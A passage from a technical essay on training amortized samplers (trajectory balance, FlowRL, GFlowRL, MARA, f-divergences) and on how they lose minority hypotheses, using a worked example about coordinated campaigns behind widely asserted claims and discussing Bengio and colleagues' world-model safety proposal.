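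*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. It compared trajectory balance with PPO and with GRPO, a simpler method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
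| 32 billion parameters | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL does use importance weights, kept within upper and lower limits. Without them, the average for the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues explain that trajectory balance assumes draws from the current model. It needs such draws to be equivalent to reverse KL, but its exact solution is the same with or without the weights. Their result suggests that weights can still help a large model learn from slightly outdated draws in a short training run.

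FlowRL also departs from the exact loss in another way. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can produce enormous updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log-probabilities by the answer's length. Setting their modified loss to zero gives

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = length × (β × reward − log Z)

The trained model π therefore no longer draws answers in proportion to the original model's probability times a fixed function of the reward. (FlowRL multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it.) A given difference in reward changes the relative log-probability of two 1,000-token answers ten times as much as that of two 100-token answers. This may be harmless when the goal is to solve more math problems, but a sampler meant to match the posterior would draw answers with the wrong probabilities. Accuracy scores can't be used to detect this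 error, because a model can solve more problems without proposing each line of reasoning at the right frequency.

The learned Z also caused problems in FlowRL. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, point out that the language model starts well trained, while the small network that estimates Z starts from random values and has only a few hundred updates to learn. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, average math accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% with the learned estimates. This fits Proposition 1, since on-policy the value of Z doesn't affect the average update. But a bad estimate can still make individual updates highly unstable. In FlowRL's training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps.

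GFlowRL estimates log Z from the group of answers the model has already generated for each question. Liu and colleagues found that minimizing the variance of log R − log q alone barely improved on the original model, so their method also caps unusually large errors and keeps importance weights. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL reached 40.9% on the same six sets of problems, and 37.0% without the cap. An AI judge rated the variety of its solutions at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO.

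The method also worked on a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge. Average math accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.4% after 30 training steps, while GRPO reached 82.4% after 100.

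## How samplers lose minority hypotheses, and how to keep them

Higher scores on math problems don't show whether a sampler still proposes less probable explanations. In the running example, the explanation most at risk is "false, with a campaign", which has a posterior probability of 0.370 after three assertions. A common account of why samplers lose such explanations is that reverse KL drops modes (the separate peaks of a distribution), while forward KL covers them all.

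This is not true in general, because both divergences are zero only when the sampler equals the posterior. A sampler that can represent the posterior, and is trained to the minimum, will therefore match it under either divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target that has more than one peak. A single bell curve settled on one peak when fitted with reverse KL and spread over all of them when fitted with forward KL. When the sampler had a separate adjustable probability for each value, both divergences recovered the whole target.

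The same holds in the running example for a sampler with one adjustable score per explanation. Reverse KL then has no second minimum where training could get stuck. A sampler can still lose a hypothesis if it is too simple to represent the posterior, if it never samples the hypothesis during training, or if its training target is sharper than the posterior.

### Samplers too simple for the posterior

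Suppose a sampler draws t and b independently, as the original recognition network of the wake-sleep algorithm did. It can adjust only q(t = 1), the probability that the claim is true, and q(b = 1), the probability of a campaign. In the posterior, the two variables are closely linked. The odds that the claim is true are 0.2829/0.0113, or about 25 to 1, without a campaign and 0.0120/0.1800, or 1 to 15, with one.

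Setting the gradient of the reverse KL to zero gives two conditions:

log-odds of a true claim = 3.22 − 5.92 × q(b = 1)

log-odds of a campaign = 2.76 − 5.92 × q(t = 1)

The first is an average of log 25 and log 1/15, weighted by how often the sampler proposes a campaign. The second has the same form with the variables swapped. Together they reinforce whichever hypothesis the sampler already gives more probability. If the sampler assigns more probability to the claim being true, it proposes fewer campaigns, which raises that probability further.

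Reverse KL therefore has two local minima. A sampler that starts with probabilities of 0.5 for truth and 0.5 for a campaign ends with a 0.947 probability that the claim is true. One that starts at 0.2 for truth and 0.8 for a campaign ends at 0.113 for truth.

| Explanation | Posterior | Reverse KL, even start | Reverse KL, suspicious start | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, no campaign | 0.582 | 0.896 | 0.012 | 0.367 |
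| True, with a campaign | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.101 | 0.239 |
| False, with a campaign | 0.370 | 0.003 | 0.789 | 0.155 |
| False, no campaign | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.097 | 0.238 |
| Claim is true | 0.607 | 0.947 | 0.113 | 0.607 |

From the even start, the sampler proposes the minority hypothesis only 0.3% of the time. Its answer of 0.947 is also the posterior for the recipe without campaigns. The match to three digits is a coincidence, but the two errors are similar because this sampler almost excludes campaigns, although its generative model includes them.

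A sampler trained with forward KL, as in the sleep phase, correctly estimates the probability that the claim is true, but it puts 48% of its proposals on two combinations that have 5% of the posterior probability. Forward KL is the better choice for readers who only want to know whether the claim is true, but a poor one if they want to read the explanations.

The direct remedy is to draw t first and then b given t, but an explanation with 300 variables then takes 300 steps instead of one. Language models already generate text this way, one token at a time, so this kind of loss should matter less for them.

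Samplers of continuous variables can be too rigid as well. Sendera, Kim and colleagues studied samplers that reach a proposal through a series of small random steps (*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers*, 2024). When each of ten steps added a fixed amount of noise, the last step blurred the narrow peaks of the target. Letting the network set the amount of noise raised the estimated ELBO from −1.67 to −0.62.

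### Hypotheses the sampler never tries

On-policy training can only correct explanations that the sampler proposes. Suppose a flexible sampler proposes "false, with a campaign" once in a million draws. Training with 64 draws in each of 10,000 updates makes 640,000 draws, and the chance that the explanation appears even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^640,000 = 0.47

If that explanation never appears, the sampler learns to match only the other three. Their joint weights add up to 0.306, so trajectory balance converges to Z = 0.306 instead of 0.4862, and the sampler outputs "true" 96.3% of the time. The loss is then practically zero on every draw the sampler makes, so detecting the omission requires proposals from another source.

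A less extreme case shows why recovery can be slow. Suppose a flexible sampler has the probabilities in the "even start" column above, and Z is correct. The squared trajectory balance error for the neglected explanation is

(log [0.00288 / 0.370])² = 23.6

In on-policy training, this error has a weight of only 0.003, so it adds about 0.07 to the average loss. If the draws came from the posterior, its weight would be 0.37 and it would add 8.7, or 98% of the total. On-policy training still moves the sampler in the right direction on average, but the sampler rarely draws the explanation that most needs correcting. Switching between on-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL doesn't help, because their average gradients point in the same direction.

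### Targets sharper than the posterior

A sampler may also match its target perfectly and still neglect a hypothesis if the target isn't the posterior. The ELBO is the average logarithm of the joint weight R(z) plus the sampler's entropy, which rewards variety. An engineer who values the best explanation over variety might multiply the entropy by a factor β below 1. The best sampler then draws explanations in proportion to R(z) raised to the power 1/β, which matches the posterior only when β = 1.

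| β | Power | Claim is true | False, with a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.370 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

More training and better exploration only bring the sampler closer to these wrong numbers. Sampling temperature can cause a similar distortion after training. Zhu and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 0.6, a common setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and renormalizes. At that temperature, a perfect sampler that wrote t as a single token would answer "true" 67% of the time.

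Reinforcement learning for language models usually has this kind of target. It rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty of β times the reverse KL divergence from the original model, π_ref. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β), the same target that Bartoldson and colleagues train toward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as an alternative with the same probability under π_ref. Even with unlimited computing power, a model trained to this optimum would effectively give one answer.

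In the running example, we could use the prior as π_ref and the log-likelihood as the reward. The formula gives the posterior when β = 1, but the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.14 when β = 0.1 and to 0.06 when β = 0.001. Here the sampler loses the most probable explanation instead of the minority one, because three assertions are certain under a campaign but have only a 73% chance under honest sources. Sharpening the likelihood alone makes the probability that the claim is true too low, while sharpening the whole posterior makes it too high.

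A different problem arises when several answers receive the same reward, as correct answers to math problems usually do. The reward factor cancels, so their relative probabilities remain as they were in the original model, whatever the value of β. If 5% of the original model's answers describe a suspected campaign, and all answers receive the same reward, the optimal trained model still produces such answers 5% of the time.

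GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2 in a required format. Either number received a reward of 1. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to write. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because it predicts that the original ratio survives. Random drift during training presumably helped eliminate the other number.

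Their remedy, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards:

1. In each batch, a program finds the answers whose reward is above a chosen threshold.
2. Among these, it picks the one the original model considers most probable, as an anchor.
3. Every other good answer y gets the anchor's reward plus β × [log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y)].

The extra reward exactly offsets the original model's preference, so all good answers are equally probable in the target distribution. In many runs of the number task, the sampler then learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often.

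Results on realistic tasks were more mixed. On creative questions, a version of MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. Its answers were still less diverse in meaning than the original model's, scoring 0.193 against 0.220. In one molecule-design task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they did not cover a larger number of structurally distinct groups.

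MARA is also designed for a different goal from posterior inference. If the answers that suggest a campaign were grouped as one option and all the others as a second, MARA would raise the first group's probability from 5% to 50%, while the posterior gives 39.5%. If the generative model can provide the joint weight, using its logarithm with β = 1 is better for an amortized sampler.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself causes mode collapse, and that the KL penalty used to counteract it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model gives it. An outcome then gains probability when this ratio is above average, so training settles where the ratio is equal for all outcomes, which makes probability proportional to reward. However, rare outcomes produce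 very large updates, and an outcome the model never draws still produces none.

### What FlowRL's diversity shows

FlowRL is a useful test of the slogan about reverse KL because it uses reverse KL and still produces more varied answers than the baselines. Zhu and colleagues say they chose this divergence because they can sample answers from the model but not from the target. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate the variety of each method's solutions to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult math competition. FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of PPO, the most varied baseline.

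One problem was to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a given surface area and volume. The GRPO solution applied the same inequality three times, kept returning to the same steps and failed. The FlowRL solution reached the answer by assuming that two sides were equal, which reduced the problem to a cubic equation.

This variety is mainly useful among answers that earn a high reward. Zhu and colleagues set the reward multiplier to 15 and rescale rewards within each group of eight answers. If half the answers are right, the rescaled rewards for right and wrong answers differ by about two. Before the adjustment for length, a right answer's target probability is then e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times that of an equally plausible wrong one. That is sensible when a program can check the answer, but no program can check a minority hypothesis about a news story, and the hypothesis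 would disappear if it were scored as wrong.

Varied answers can also have the wrong frequencies. Liu and colleagues trained several methods on a synthetic target made of three separate bell curves in 100 dimensions. FlowRL's draws were close to uniform and missed the three peaks. A judge who rates only variety might score such a sampler highly. "False, with a campaign" should appear in 37% of proposals, so a sampler that produces it in 80% is also wrong.

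### Getting rare explanations into training

When the sampler seldom proposes an explanation, training needs another way to produce it. With trajectory balance, the simplest is to make the sampler's draws more random during training. Sendera and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional target with 25 peaks, measuring error as the logarithm of the true total weight minus the ELBO. A sampler that perfectly matched 8 of 25 equal peaks and ignored the rest would have an error of 1.14, and one that matched 21 would have an error of 0.17.

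| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| On-policy trajectory balance | 1.176 |
| With extra noise in the draws | 0.560 |
| With extra noise and local search | 0.171 |

The noise worked best when it decreased during training. Early on, noise helps the sampler find peaks, but later it wastes the network's capacity on improbable proposals.

Random exploration becomes less useful as explanations get larger. With thirty yes-or-no variables, uniform sampling would find a particular explanation about once in a billion draws.

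Local search looks for good explanations near those the sampler has already proposed. Sendera and colleagues improve a batch of proposals with an MCMC procedure that follows the gradient of the joint weight, then store the results in a replay buffer, a memory of earlier draws. Training alternates between new proposals and stored ones. For a stored explanation, they work backward to construct a sequence of steps that leads to it, then apply the trajectory balance loss to that sequence.

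Replay can keep a sampler from losing a rare explanation after it has been found. If an explanation turns up once in a million draws, one update may raise its probability only slightly, and the sampler may not draw it again for a long time. A replay buffer can include it in every batch. However, the explanation has to be found at least once, and the buffer needs separate entries for each observation. Stored draws can also become less useful with age, as in the summarization experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues.

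On a 32-dimensional target, extra noise left the error unchanged at 4.01. Adding local search raised the error to 4.57 but lowered a version of the error that emphasizes coverage from 2.68 to 0.19. The sampler found many more peaks but matched their shapes less accurately.

These targets were all fixed, so each sampler had only one distribution to learn. Sendera and colleagues also trained samplers to infer 20 hidden variables behind many different images of digits, which is closer to the amortized setting. The ELBO (higher is better) was −162.7 with on-policy trajectory balance, −148.0 with extra noise, and −245.8 with noise and local search. A loss that minimizes the variance of log R − log q, and so doesn't require learning Z, scored −102.5 on-policy and −105.4 with noise and local search. Sendera and colleagues suspect that the network struggled to learn a different Z for each image.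 These results are a reason not to choose a remedy for an amortized sampler based on single-target experiments.

They also tried giving the network the gradient of the joint weight at every step. This reduced the error on the 25 peaks to 0.206 without local search, but made each training iteration two to three times slower. Neither this method nor their local search applies directly to yes-or-no variables, which have no gradient to follow.

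The generative model also supplies rare explanations. About 18% of the cases it generates are false claims with a campaign behind them, so nobody has to search for them. A program can apply trajectory balance to generated cases too, treating each case's hidden facts as an off-policy sample. As in the sleep phase, this provides good explanations only for generated articles, not real ones.

An engineer can try to combine the benefits of the sleep phase and reverse KL by starting with the sleep phase and then training on real articles with reverse KL. A flexible sampler that has learned the posterior stays there, since reverse KL is already zero. This doesn't work for the sampler that draws t and b independently, because it is too simple to represent the posterior. It would start at the forward-KL solution, with probability 0.607 on truth and 0.395 on a campaign, and reverse KL would then raise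 the probability of truth to 0.947.

Finally, methods that stabilize training, such as GFlowRL's cap on large errors, may weaken the correction for a neglected explanation. In the running example, "false, with a campaign" has the largest error, at −4.86 before squaring. Limiting its magnitude to 1 would reduce the correction to about a fifth.

### Changing the divergence

Instead of changing the draws, an engineer can change how strongly training reacts to them. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, generalize the trajectory balance loss so that its average on-policy gradient matches that of a chosen divergence. Write Δ for the logarithm of the sampler's probability divided by the target probability. For one family, with an adjustable number α, the loss is

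L(Δ) = [e^((α − 1)Δ) − 1] / (α − 1)² − Δ / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this loss becomes Δ²/2, which is half the ordinary trajectory balance loss. At α = 0, its on-policy gradient is that of forward KL. All of these losses are minimized at Δ = 0, so they share the same exact solution, even with off-policy draws, as long as the source of the draws can produce every outcome in the target.

For the flexible sampler that gives "false, with a campaign" a probability of 0.00288, Δ is −4.86. The slope of the loss at this point measures how strongly a single draw of that explanation raises its probability.

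| α | Corresponding divergence | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | 128 |
| 0.5 | Hellinger | 21 |
| 0.75 | Between Hellinger and reverse KL | 9.5 |
| 1 | Reverse KL | 4.9 |
| 2 | Pearson | 1.0 |

Forward KL responds about 26 times as strongly as reverse KL to the neglected explanation. But that explanation appears only once in about 350 draws, so most batches of 64 contain no example of it, and the rest produce a sudden, very large update. Lower values of α therefore protect neglected explanations but make training noisier.

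Fawkes and Hartford's experiments are consistent with this. On a grid with four regions of high weight, samplers trained with α = 0 and α = 0.5 found all four and learned the distribution faster than with trajectory balance. With α = 2, the sampler stayed at the first region it found. Samplers that assemble molecules needed values much closer to 1 to train stably. Setting α to 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while 1.2 led to collapse. Gradually raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best combination of variety and reward.

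They also adapted an image generator to produce only odd or only even handwritten digits. A perfect sampler would produce each allowed digit equally often. Ordinary trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s among the even digits, while the alternatives came closer to equal frequencies. This test gives stronger evidence than a judge's diversity score because the correct frequencies are known.

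The last experiment trained language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to solve math problems, using answers generated 50 training steps earlier. The choice of loss again controlled the balance between reward and variety. Fawkes and Hartford used neither importance weights nor clipping, and found that standard GRPO could not be used with such a long delay. They had to rescale the loss because, with β = 0.005 and rewards between 0 and 1, the target weights can differ by a factor of e²⁰⁰, which is too large for the exponential in the new losses.

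Forward KL doesn't always perform best. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita, 2024) compared several divergences on four kinds of target. The table shows the average error of three methods, measured differently for the discrete targets and the bell curves.

| Target | Trajectory balance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
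| Sequences | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sets | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Forward KL was much better on the target with separate peaks, although its results varied a lot between runs. It was worse than reverse KL on sequences, which da Silva and colleagues attribute to noisy importance weights, but the difference disappeared with larger batches. They also argue that forward KL's poor results in Whitammer and colleagues' 2022 experiments may reflect biased and noisy gradient estimates rather than a flaw in the divergence.

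*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrow range of reasoning models' answers to reverse KL and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL within each group of sampled answers. It reports gains of about 4% on optimization problems and 2% on mathematical reasoning. These gains fit the slogan, but they also fit the weaker explanation that forward KL reacts more strongly to rare answers. A target built from a group of sampled answers still can't include an answer missing from the group. In the earlier reweighting example, groups of five missed "false, with a campaign" 77% of the time.

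Mixing the two divergences doesn't fix a sampler that is too simple. If the sampler draws t and b independently, an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL gives a 0.725 probability of truth. The minority hypothesis gets 7.6%, less than half its probability under forward KL alone, while the two improbable combinations together still get 40%.

Replacing the usual reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL penalty toward the original model changes the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so training with the new penalty can still favor a single answer.

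### Which explanations disappear

Losing a hypothesis matters most for truth when the hypothesis is that a claim is widely asserted but false. In the running example, the sampler that draws t and b independently loses this explanation from an even start, and sharpening the whole posterior also reduces the explanation's probability. A sampler initialized from a language model has a further disadvantage, because at first it proposes a campaign only as often as commentators do, and it will propose a detailed account of who organized the campaign much less often.

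Detail also makes the effect of sharpening worse. A world model wouldn't have a single explanation called "a campaign". Suppose ten groups are equally likely to be behind it. The posterior probability of truth remains 0.607, but each version of "false, with a campaign" now has a probability of only 0.037. Squaring the posterior then raises the probability of truth to 0.96, instead of 0.71 when the campaign was a single explanation. This happens because "the claim is true and the sources checked it" is still a single explanation, while the campaign's probability is split among ten.

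Ten explanations drawn from the posterior include "false, with a campaign" at least once 99% of the time, but ten drawn from the sampler that gives it 0.3% include it about 3% of the time. Someone who asks that sampler for ten explanations would usually see no sign that the sources might have coordinated.

Squaring the posterior can also cause the opposite error, in which the sampler too often rejects a true claim that many honest sources have reported. After ten unanimous assertions, the claim is true with probability 0.450, and the most probable explanation is a false claim with a campaign. Squaring lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.36.

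## Whether the risk moves entirely onto the generative model

A sampler that no longer produces the explanation "false, with a campaign" gives a wrong answer even though its generative model contains the right one. Advocates of training samplers on a model expect such errors to shrink as computing power grows. The shortcut of treating assertions as true would then remain only where the generative model contains it.

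### The case for separation

In 2023, Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, described reasoning as knowledge plus inference and argued that knowledge should be compact, while inference benefits from the largest network available. A world model has to be learned from limited data, which a very large network can overfit. Inference needs the larger network because good answers are hard to find even when the knowledge is simple. Go, for example, has only a few rules, but playing it at champion level takes a very large network. Current language models use one network for both.

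Bengio and Hu proposed training a large amortized sampler to be consistent with a separate world model. The training examples are questions put to the world model, so only computing power limits their number, and even a huge sampler would not easily overfit.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases an AI safety proposal on this idea. Bengio and colleagues formalized a later version of the design in 2026. In the proposal, only the world model has to learn from real data, and the sampler can in principle learn entirely from synthetic data. The paper compares this to self-play in Go. A program that imitates expert games can at best play like the experts, but AlphaGo surpassed them by training on games it generated from the rules.

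The paper also claims that more computing power brings a GFlowNet closer to a well-defined target, because a GFlowNet with zero loss matches the model's posterior exactly. It contrasts this with a network that imitates human answers, which is limited by the supply of human data. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that matching the posterior in their 2026 design is an optimization problem that requires more computation, not more data.

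This is a real advantage in the running example, where a perfect text predictor outputs 0.926 after three assertions and a perfect sampler for the full recipe outputs 0.607. The argument is strong as a description of where training would end, but it depends on training reaching that point.

### The exact result

For a given observation, let q be the sampler's probability that the claim is true, p the generative model's, and r the correct probability under the process that really produced the observation. The sampler's total error is

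q − r = (q − p) + (p − r)

The first bracket is the sampler's error and the second is the model's. If the model is fixed and the sampler has zero divergence from the posterior on this observation, the first bracket is zero and any remaining shortcut comes from the model.

An answer of 0.947 has a total error of 0.340. This error comes entirely from the sampler when the full recipe is used with the sampler that draws t and b independently, and entirely from the model when the recipe that leaves out campaigns is used with a perfect sampler.

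A nearly perfect sampler is nearly as good. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

|q − p| ≤ √(KL / 2)

for either direction of the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore allows an error of at most 0.07 in the probability of truth. But this limit applies to each observation separately, while training minimizes an average. An average of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 1 on one observation in a hundred, and on that observation the inequality allows an error of 0.71. The sampler has to be accurate on every observation that matters, including rare ones.

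The result also requires the model to give the observation nonzero probability. If the model assumes that sources never assert false claims, it gives zero probability to two sources contradicting each other. When two sources do, the posterior is undefined, and any answer satisfies the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests rejecting such queries. A builder can often avoid the problem by giving every source some chance of being wrong.

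### Samplers that stop short of the optimum

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how far real samplers fall short. They split the difference between log p(x) and the ELBO into two parts:

- The approximation gap is what remains when the sampler outputs the best distribution it can express for that observation.
- The amortization gap is the additional loss from using one network for all observations.

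To separate the gaps, they optimized the distribution for each image individually instead of using the network's output. They compared a simple sampler, which draws each latent value independently from a bell curve, with a more flexible one. The table shows the gaps in nats per training image.

| Images | Sampler | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
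| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the harder images, the flexible sampler greatly reduced the approximation gap but not the amortization gap. A larger network lowered the flexible sampler's amortization gap from 1.41 to 0.75 on digits and from 4.66 to 3.76 on clothing.

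*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a sampler with too much capacity generalizes poorly when real data are limited, and that limiting its capacity can keep both the sampler and the generative model from overfitting. Bengio and Hu's unlimited synthetic examples would avoid this problem, as long as they resemble real observations.

Later work identifies other sources of error. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) adds an optimization gap, the error that remains when training stops before the network reaches the best answers it can represent. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) examines networks that receive only part of a sequence of observations. In the running example, a sampler that must infer t from the first source alone would give 0.541 whenever that source asserts the claim. The correct answer is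 0.607 if the other two sources also assert it and 0.054 if neither does.

These gaps measure only size, so they don't show whether samplers err toward treating assertions as truth. A version of the example with ten sources shows how this could happen. The posterior probability of truth is above 0.999 after nine assertions but only 0.450 after ten, because campaigns make every source agree. Suppose a very simple network counts the assertions and converts the count to a probability with an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Trained on unlimited cases from the full recipe, it gives about 0.60 after nine and 0.71 after ten.

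This network could output any probability for a single case, so its error comes entirely from amortization. It has learned that more assertions make a claim more likely to be true, which is correct except in unanimous cases. A large enough network could learn this exception with enough training on those cases. A sampler can therefore learn the shortcut even when its generative model doesn't contain it.

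LawZero's analysis allows for errors of this kind. Bengio and colleagues assume, without proving it, that training converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries users will ask. From this they derive a property called epistemic caution, which means that the share of queries on which the predictor fails shrinks toward zero as training continues. The predictor fails on a query if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior is more than ρ from that same end, where ρ is a chosen tolerance.

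An answer of 0.947 when the posterior is 0.607 counts as a failure with ρ = 0.2 but not with ρ = 0.1, because it is just below the 0.95 threshold. The property covers every tolerance, but only in the limit, so a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries. The paper's safety theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. If too little training lets a campaign mislead a sampler, the error would usually be of this kind.

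### When the model learns from the sampler

The exact result assumes a fixed model, but Bengio and Hu's long-term plan is to learn the world model and the sampler at the same time. The sampler's limits can then affect what the world model learns.

Joint training usually raises the ELBO, which equals log p(x) minus the reverse KL. It can do this by making the observations more probable under the model or by changing the model so that its posterior is easier for the sampler to match.

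For three assertions, log p(x) is −0.721 under the full recipe and −1.178 under the recipe without campaigns, an advantage of 0.457 nats for the full recipe. With a sampler that draws t and b independently, the full recipe's ELBO is only −1.170. The recipe without campaigns has no b, so the same sampler matches its posterior exactly and its ELBO equals its log p(x), −1.178. Measured by the ELBO, the full recipe's advantage is only 0.009 nats (computed before rounding). If a prior that favors simple models penalizes the campaign variable by 10 nats, 22 unanimous records are enough to outweigh the penalty when the recipes are compared by likelihood, but more than 1,100 are needed when they are compared by the ELBO.

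The ranking reverses when scores are averaged over all records that the full recipe produces, including those in which only some sources assert the claim. The next table gives these averages and adds a third recipe, in which campaigns accompany 78% of true claims and 11.6% of false ones. Scores are in nats per record, relative to the full recipe's log-likelihood.

| Recipe | Log-likelihood | ELBO with the independent sampler | Probability of truth after three assertions, exact inference |
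|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0 | −0.218 | 0.607 |
| No campaigns | −0.071 | −0.071 | 0.947 |
| Campaigns mostly behind true claims | −0.018 | −0.018 | 0.818 |

The full recipe, which produced the data, has the best likelihood and the worst ELBO. The third recipe models campaigns incorrectly, but t and b happen to be independent in its posterior after three assertions, so the simple sampler can match that posterior exactly. Training both parts on the ELBO would favor this recipe over the correct one.

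The sampler can damage the model from the first update. Suppose the model starts as the full recipe, and a program re-estimates how often campaigns occur by treating the sampler's proposals as correct, as the wake phase of wake-sleep does. With the sampler that outputs 0.947, the estimated share of false claims with a campaign falls from 30% to 0.3%. Even a perfect sampler would then not help, because the updated model's own posterior is 0.943. An auditor who examined only the finished system would correctly find the shortcut in the model, although it came from the sampler.

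Cremer and colleagues found signs of this effect in trained autoencoders. In a model of digits trained with the simple sampler, the best simple distribution for each image fell short of the log-likelihood by 1.43 nats on average. In a model trained with the flexible sampler, the best simple distribution fell short by 24.6 nats. The first model had apparently learned posteriors that a simple distribution could match. The effect was much smaller without a schedule that gradually phases in the ELBO's entropy term, with gaps of 1.02 and 2.73 nats.

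Statisticians had studied the same bias in time series. In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) showed analytically that alternating between approximating the posterior and refitting the model to that approximation produces systematically biased parameters. The method's uncertainty estimates could also be smallest where the approximation was worst. *Scalable Bayesian Learning for State Space Models using Variational Inference* (2018) describes one case from their work, in which an approximation that treats the components of the hidden state as independent underestimates how strongly each state depends on the previous one.

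Turner and Sahani found that simpler approximations sometimes gave less biased parameters than more complicated ones. The bias depends on how the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO changes with the model's parameters. At the parameters that maximize the likelihood, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, so the slope of the ELBO is the slope of the gap with its sign reversed. A simpler approximation can therefore have a larger gap and still cause less bias, and it causes none if the gap is the same for all parameters. *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020) also predicts that learned parameters will be biased toward regions where the bound is tighter.

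A richer sampler is still sometimes necessary. Cheema's *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* proves that, for one class of time-series models, an approximation has to represent the dependence between the hidden states and the rules that govern them, or the estimate of random noise will be excessively biased.

Even a perfectly trained sampler doesn't remove the bias if it can't express the posterior. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) shows that joint training amounts to scoring each model by the ELBO it gets with the best sampler available for it, which is how the table above scores the three recipes. Imperfect training adds to the bias. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) notes that a large amortization gap moves training further from maximum likelihood. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* finds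 that a persistent gap adds an error to the learned model on the order of the gap's square root, so cutting that error to a tenth would take a gap a hundred times smaller.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this kind of feedback in the system it proposes. To judge a theory, the system needs the probability of the data under that theory, which in practice the inference machine may have to estimate. When inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, the estimate tends to be too low, so the theory's posterior probability falls. The paper gives the example of quantum physics, which takes too much computation to apply directly to large molecules, so the system would come to rely on the approximations of chemistry.

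That is a sensible outcome for chemistry, but for disputed claims the same pressure could favor the shortcut. The explanation "the claim is true and the sources checked it" takes little computation. Working out the consequences of a campaign might mean reasoning about who organized it, which outlets they could influence and what each would publish. A system short of computing power could give the campaign explanation too little weight just because it takes more computation.

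### Shared weights and text-trained starts

A sampler can also inherit the shortcut from its starting weights. An objective with a single minimum has the same best answer wherever training begins, but in practice training stops before reaching it. Training replaces the initial answers on common observations but may barely change them on rare ones. A sampler that starts as a text predictor may therefore keep predicting text in cases that training seldom covers, even when the query is about whether a claim is true.

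*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defends fine-tuning an existing language model as a short-term step because safeguards may be needed before a better system is ready, even though training from scratch would better avoid a tendency to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues require training from scratch, but they say experiments that start from a pretrained model could still provide evidence about whether their objective improves safety and reasoning.

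Training from scratch doesn't separate assertion from truth completely, because one network still answers both kinds of question. Bengio and colleagues want some sharing. The same words express a claim and report that someone made it, so a shared representation lets the network apply what it learns about one to the other. But sharing can also blur the two. In the extreme case, a network can't distinguish "Will a fourth source assert the claim?" from "Is the claim true?" and has to answer both with one number. If nine training queries in ten are about assertions, its best answer after three assertions is

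0.9 × 0.926 + 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.894

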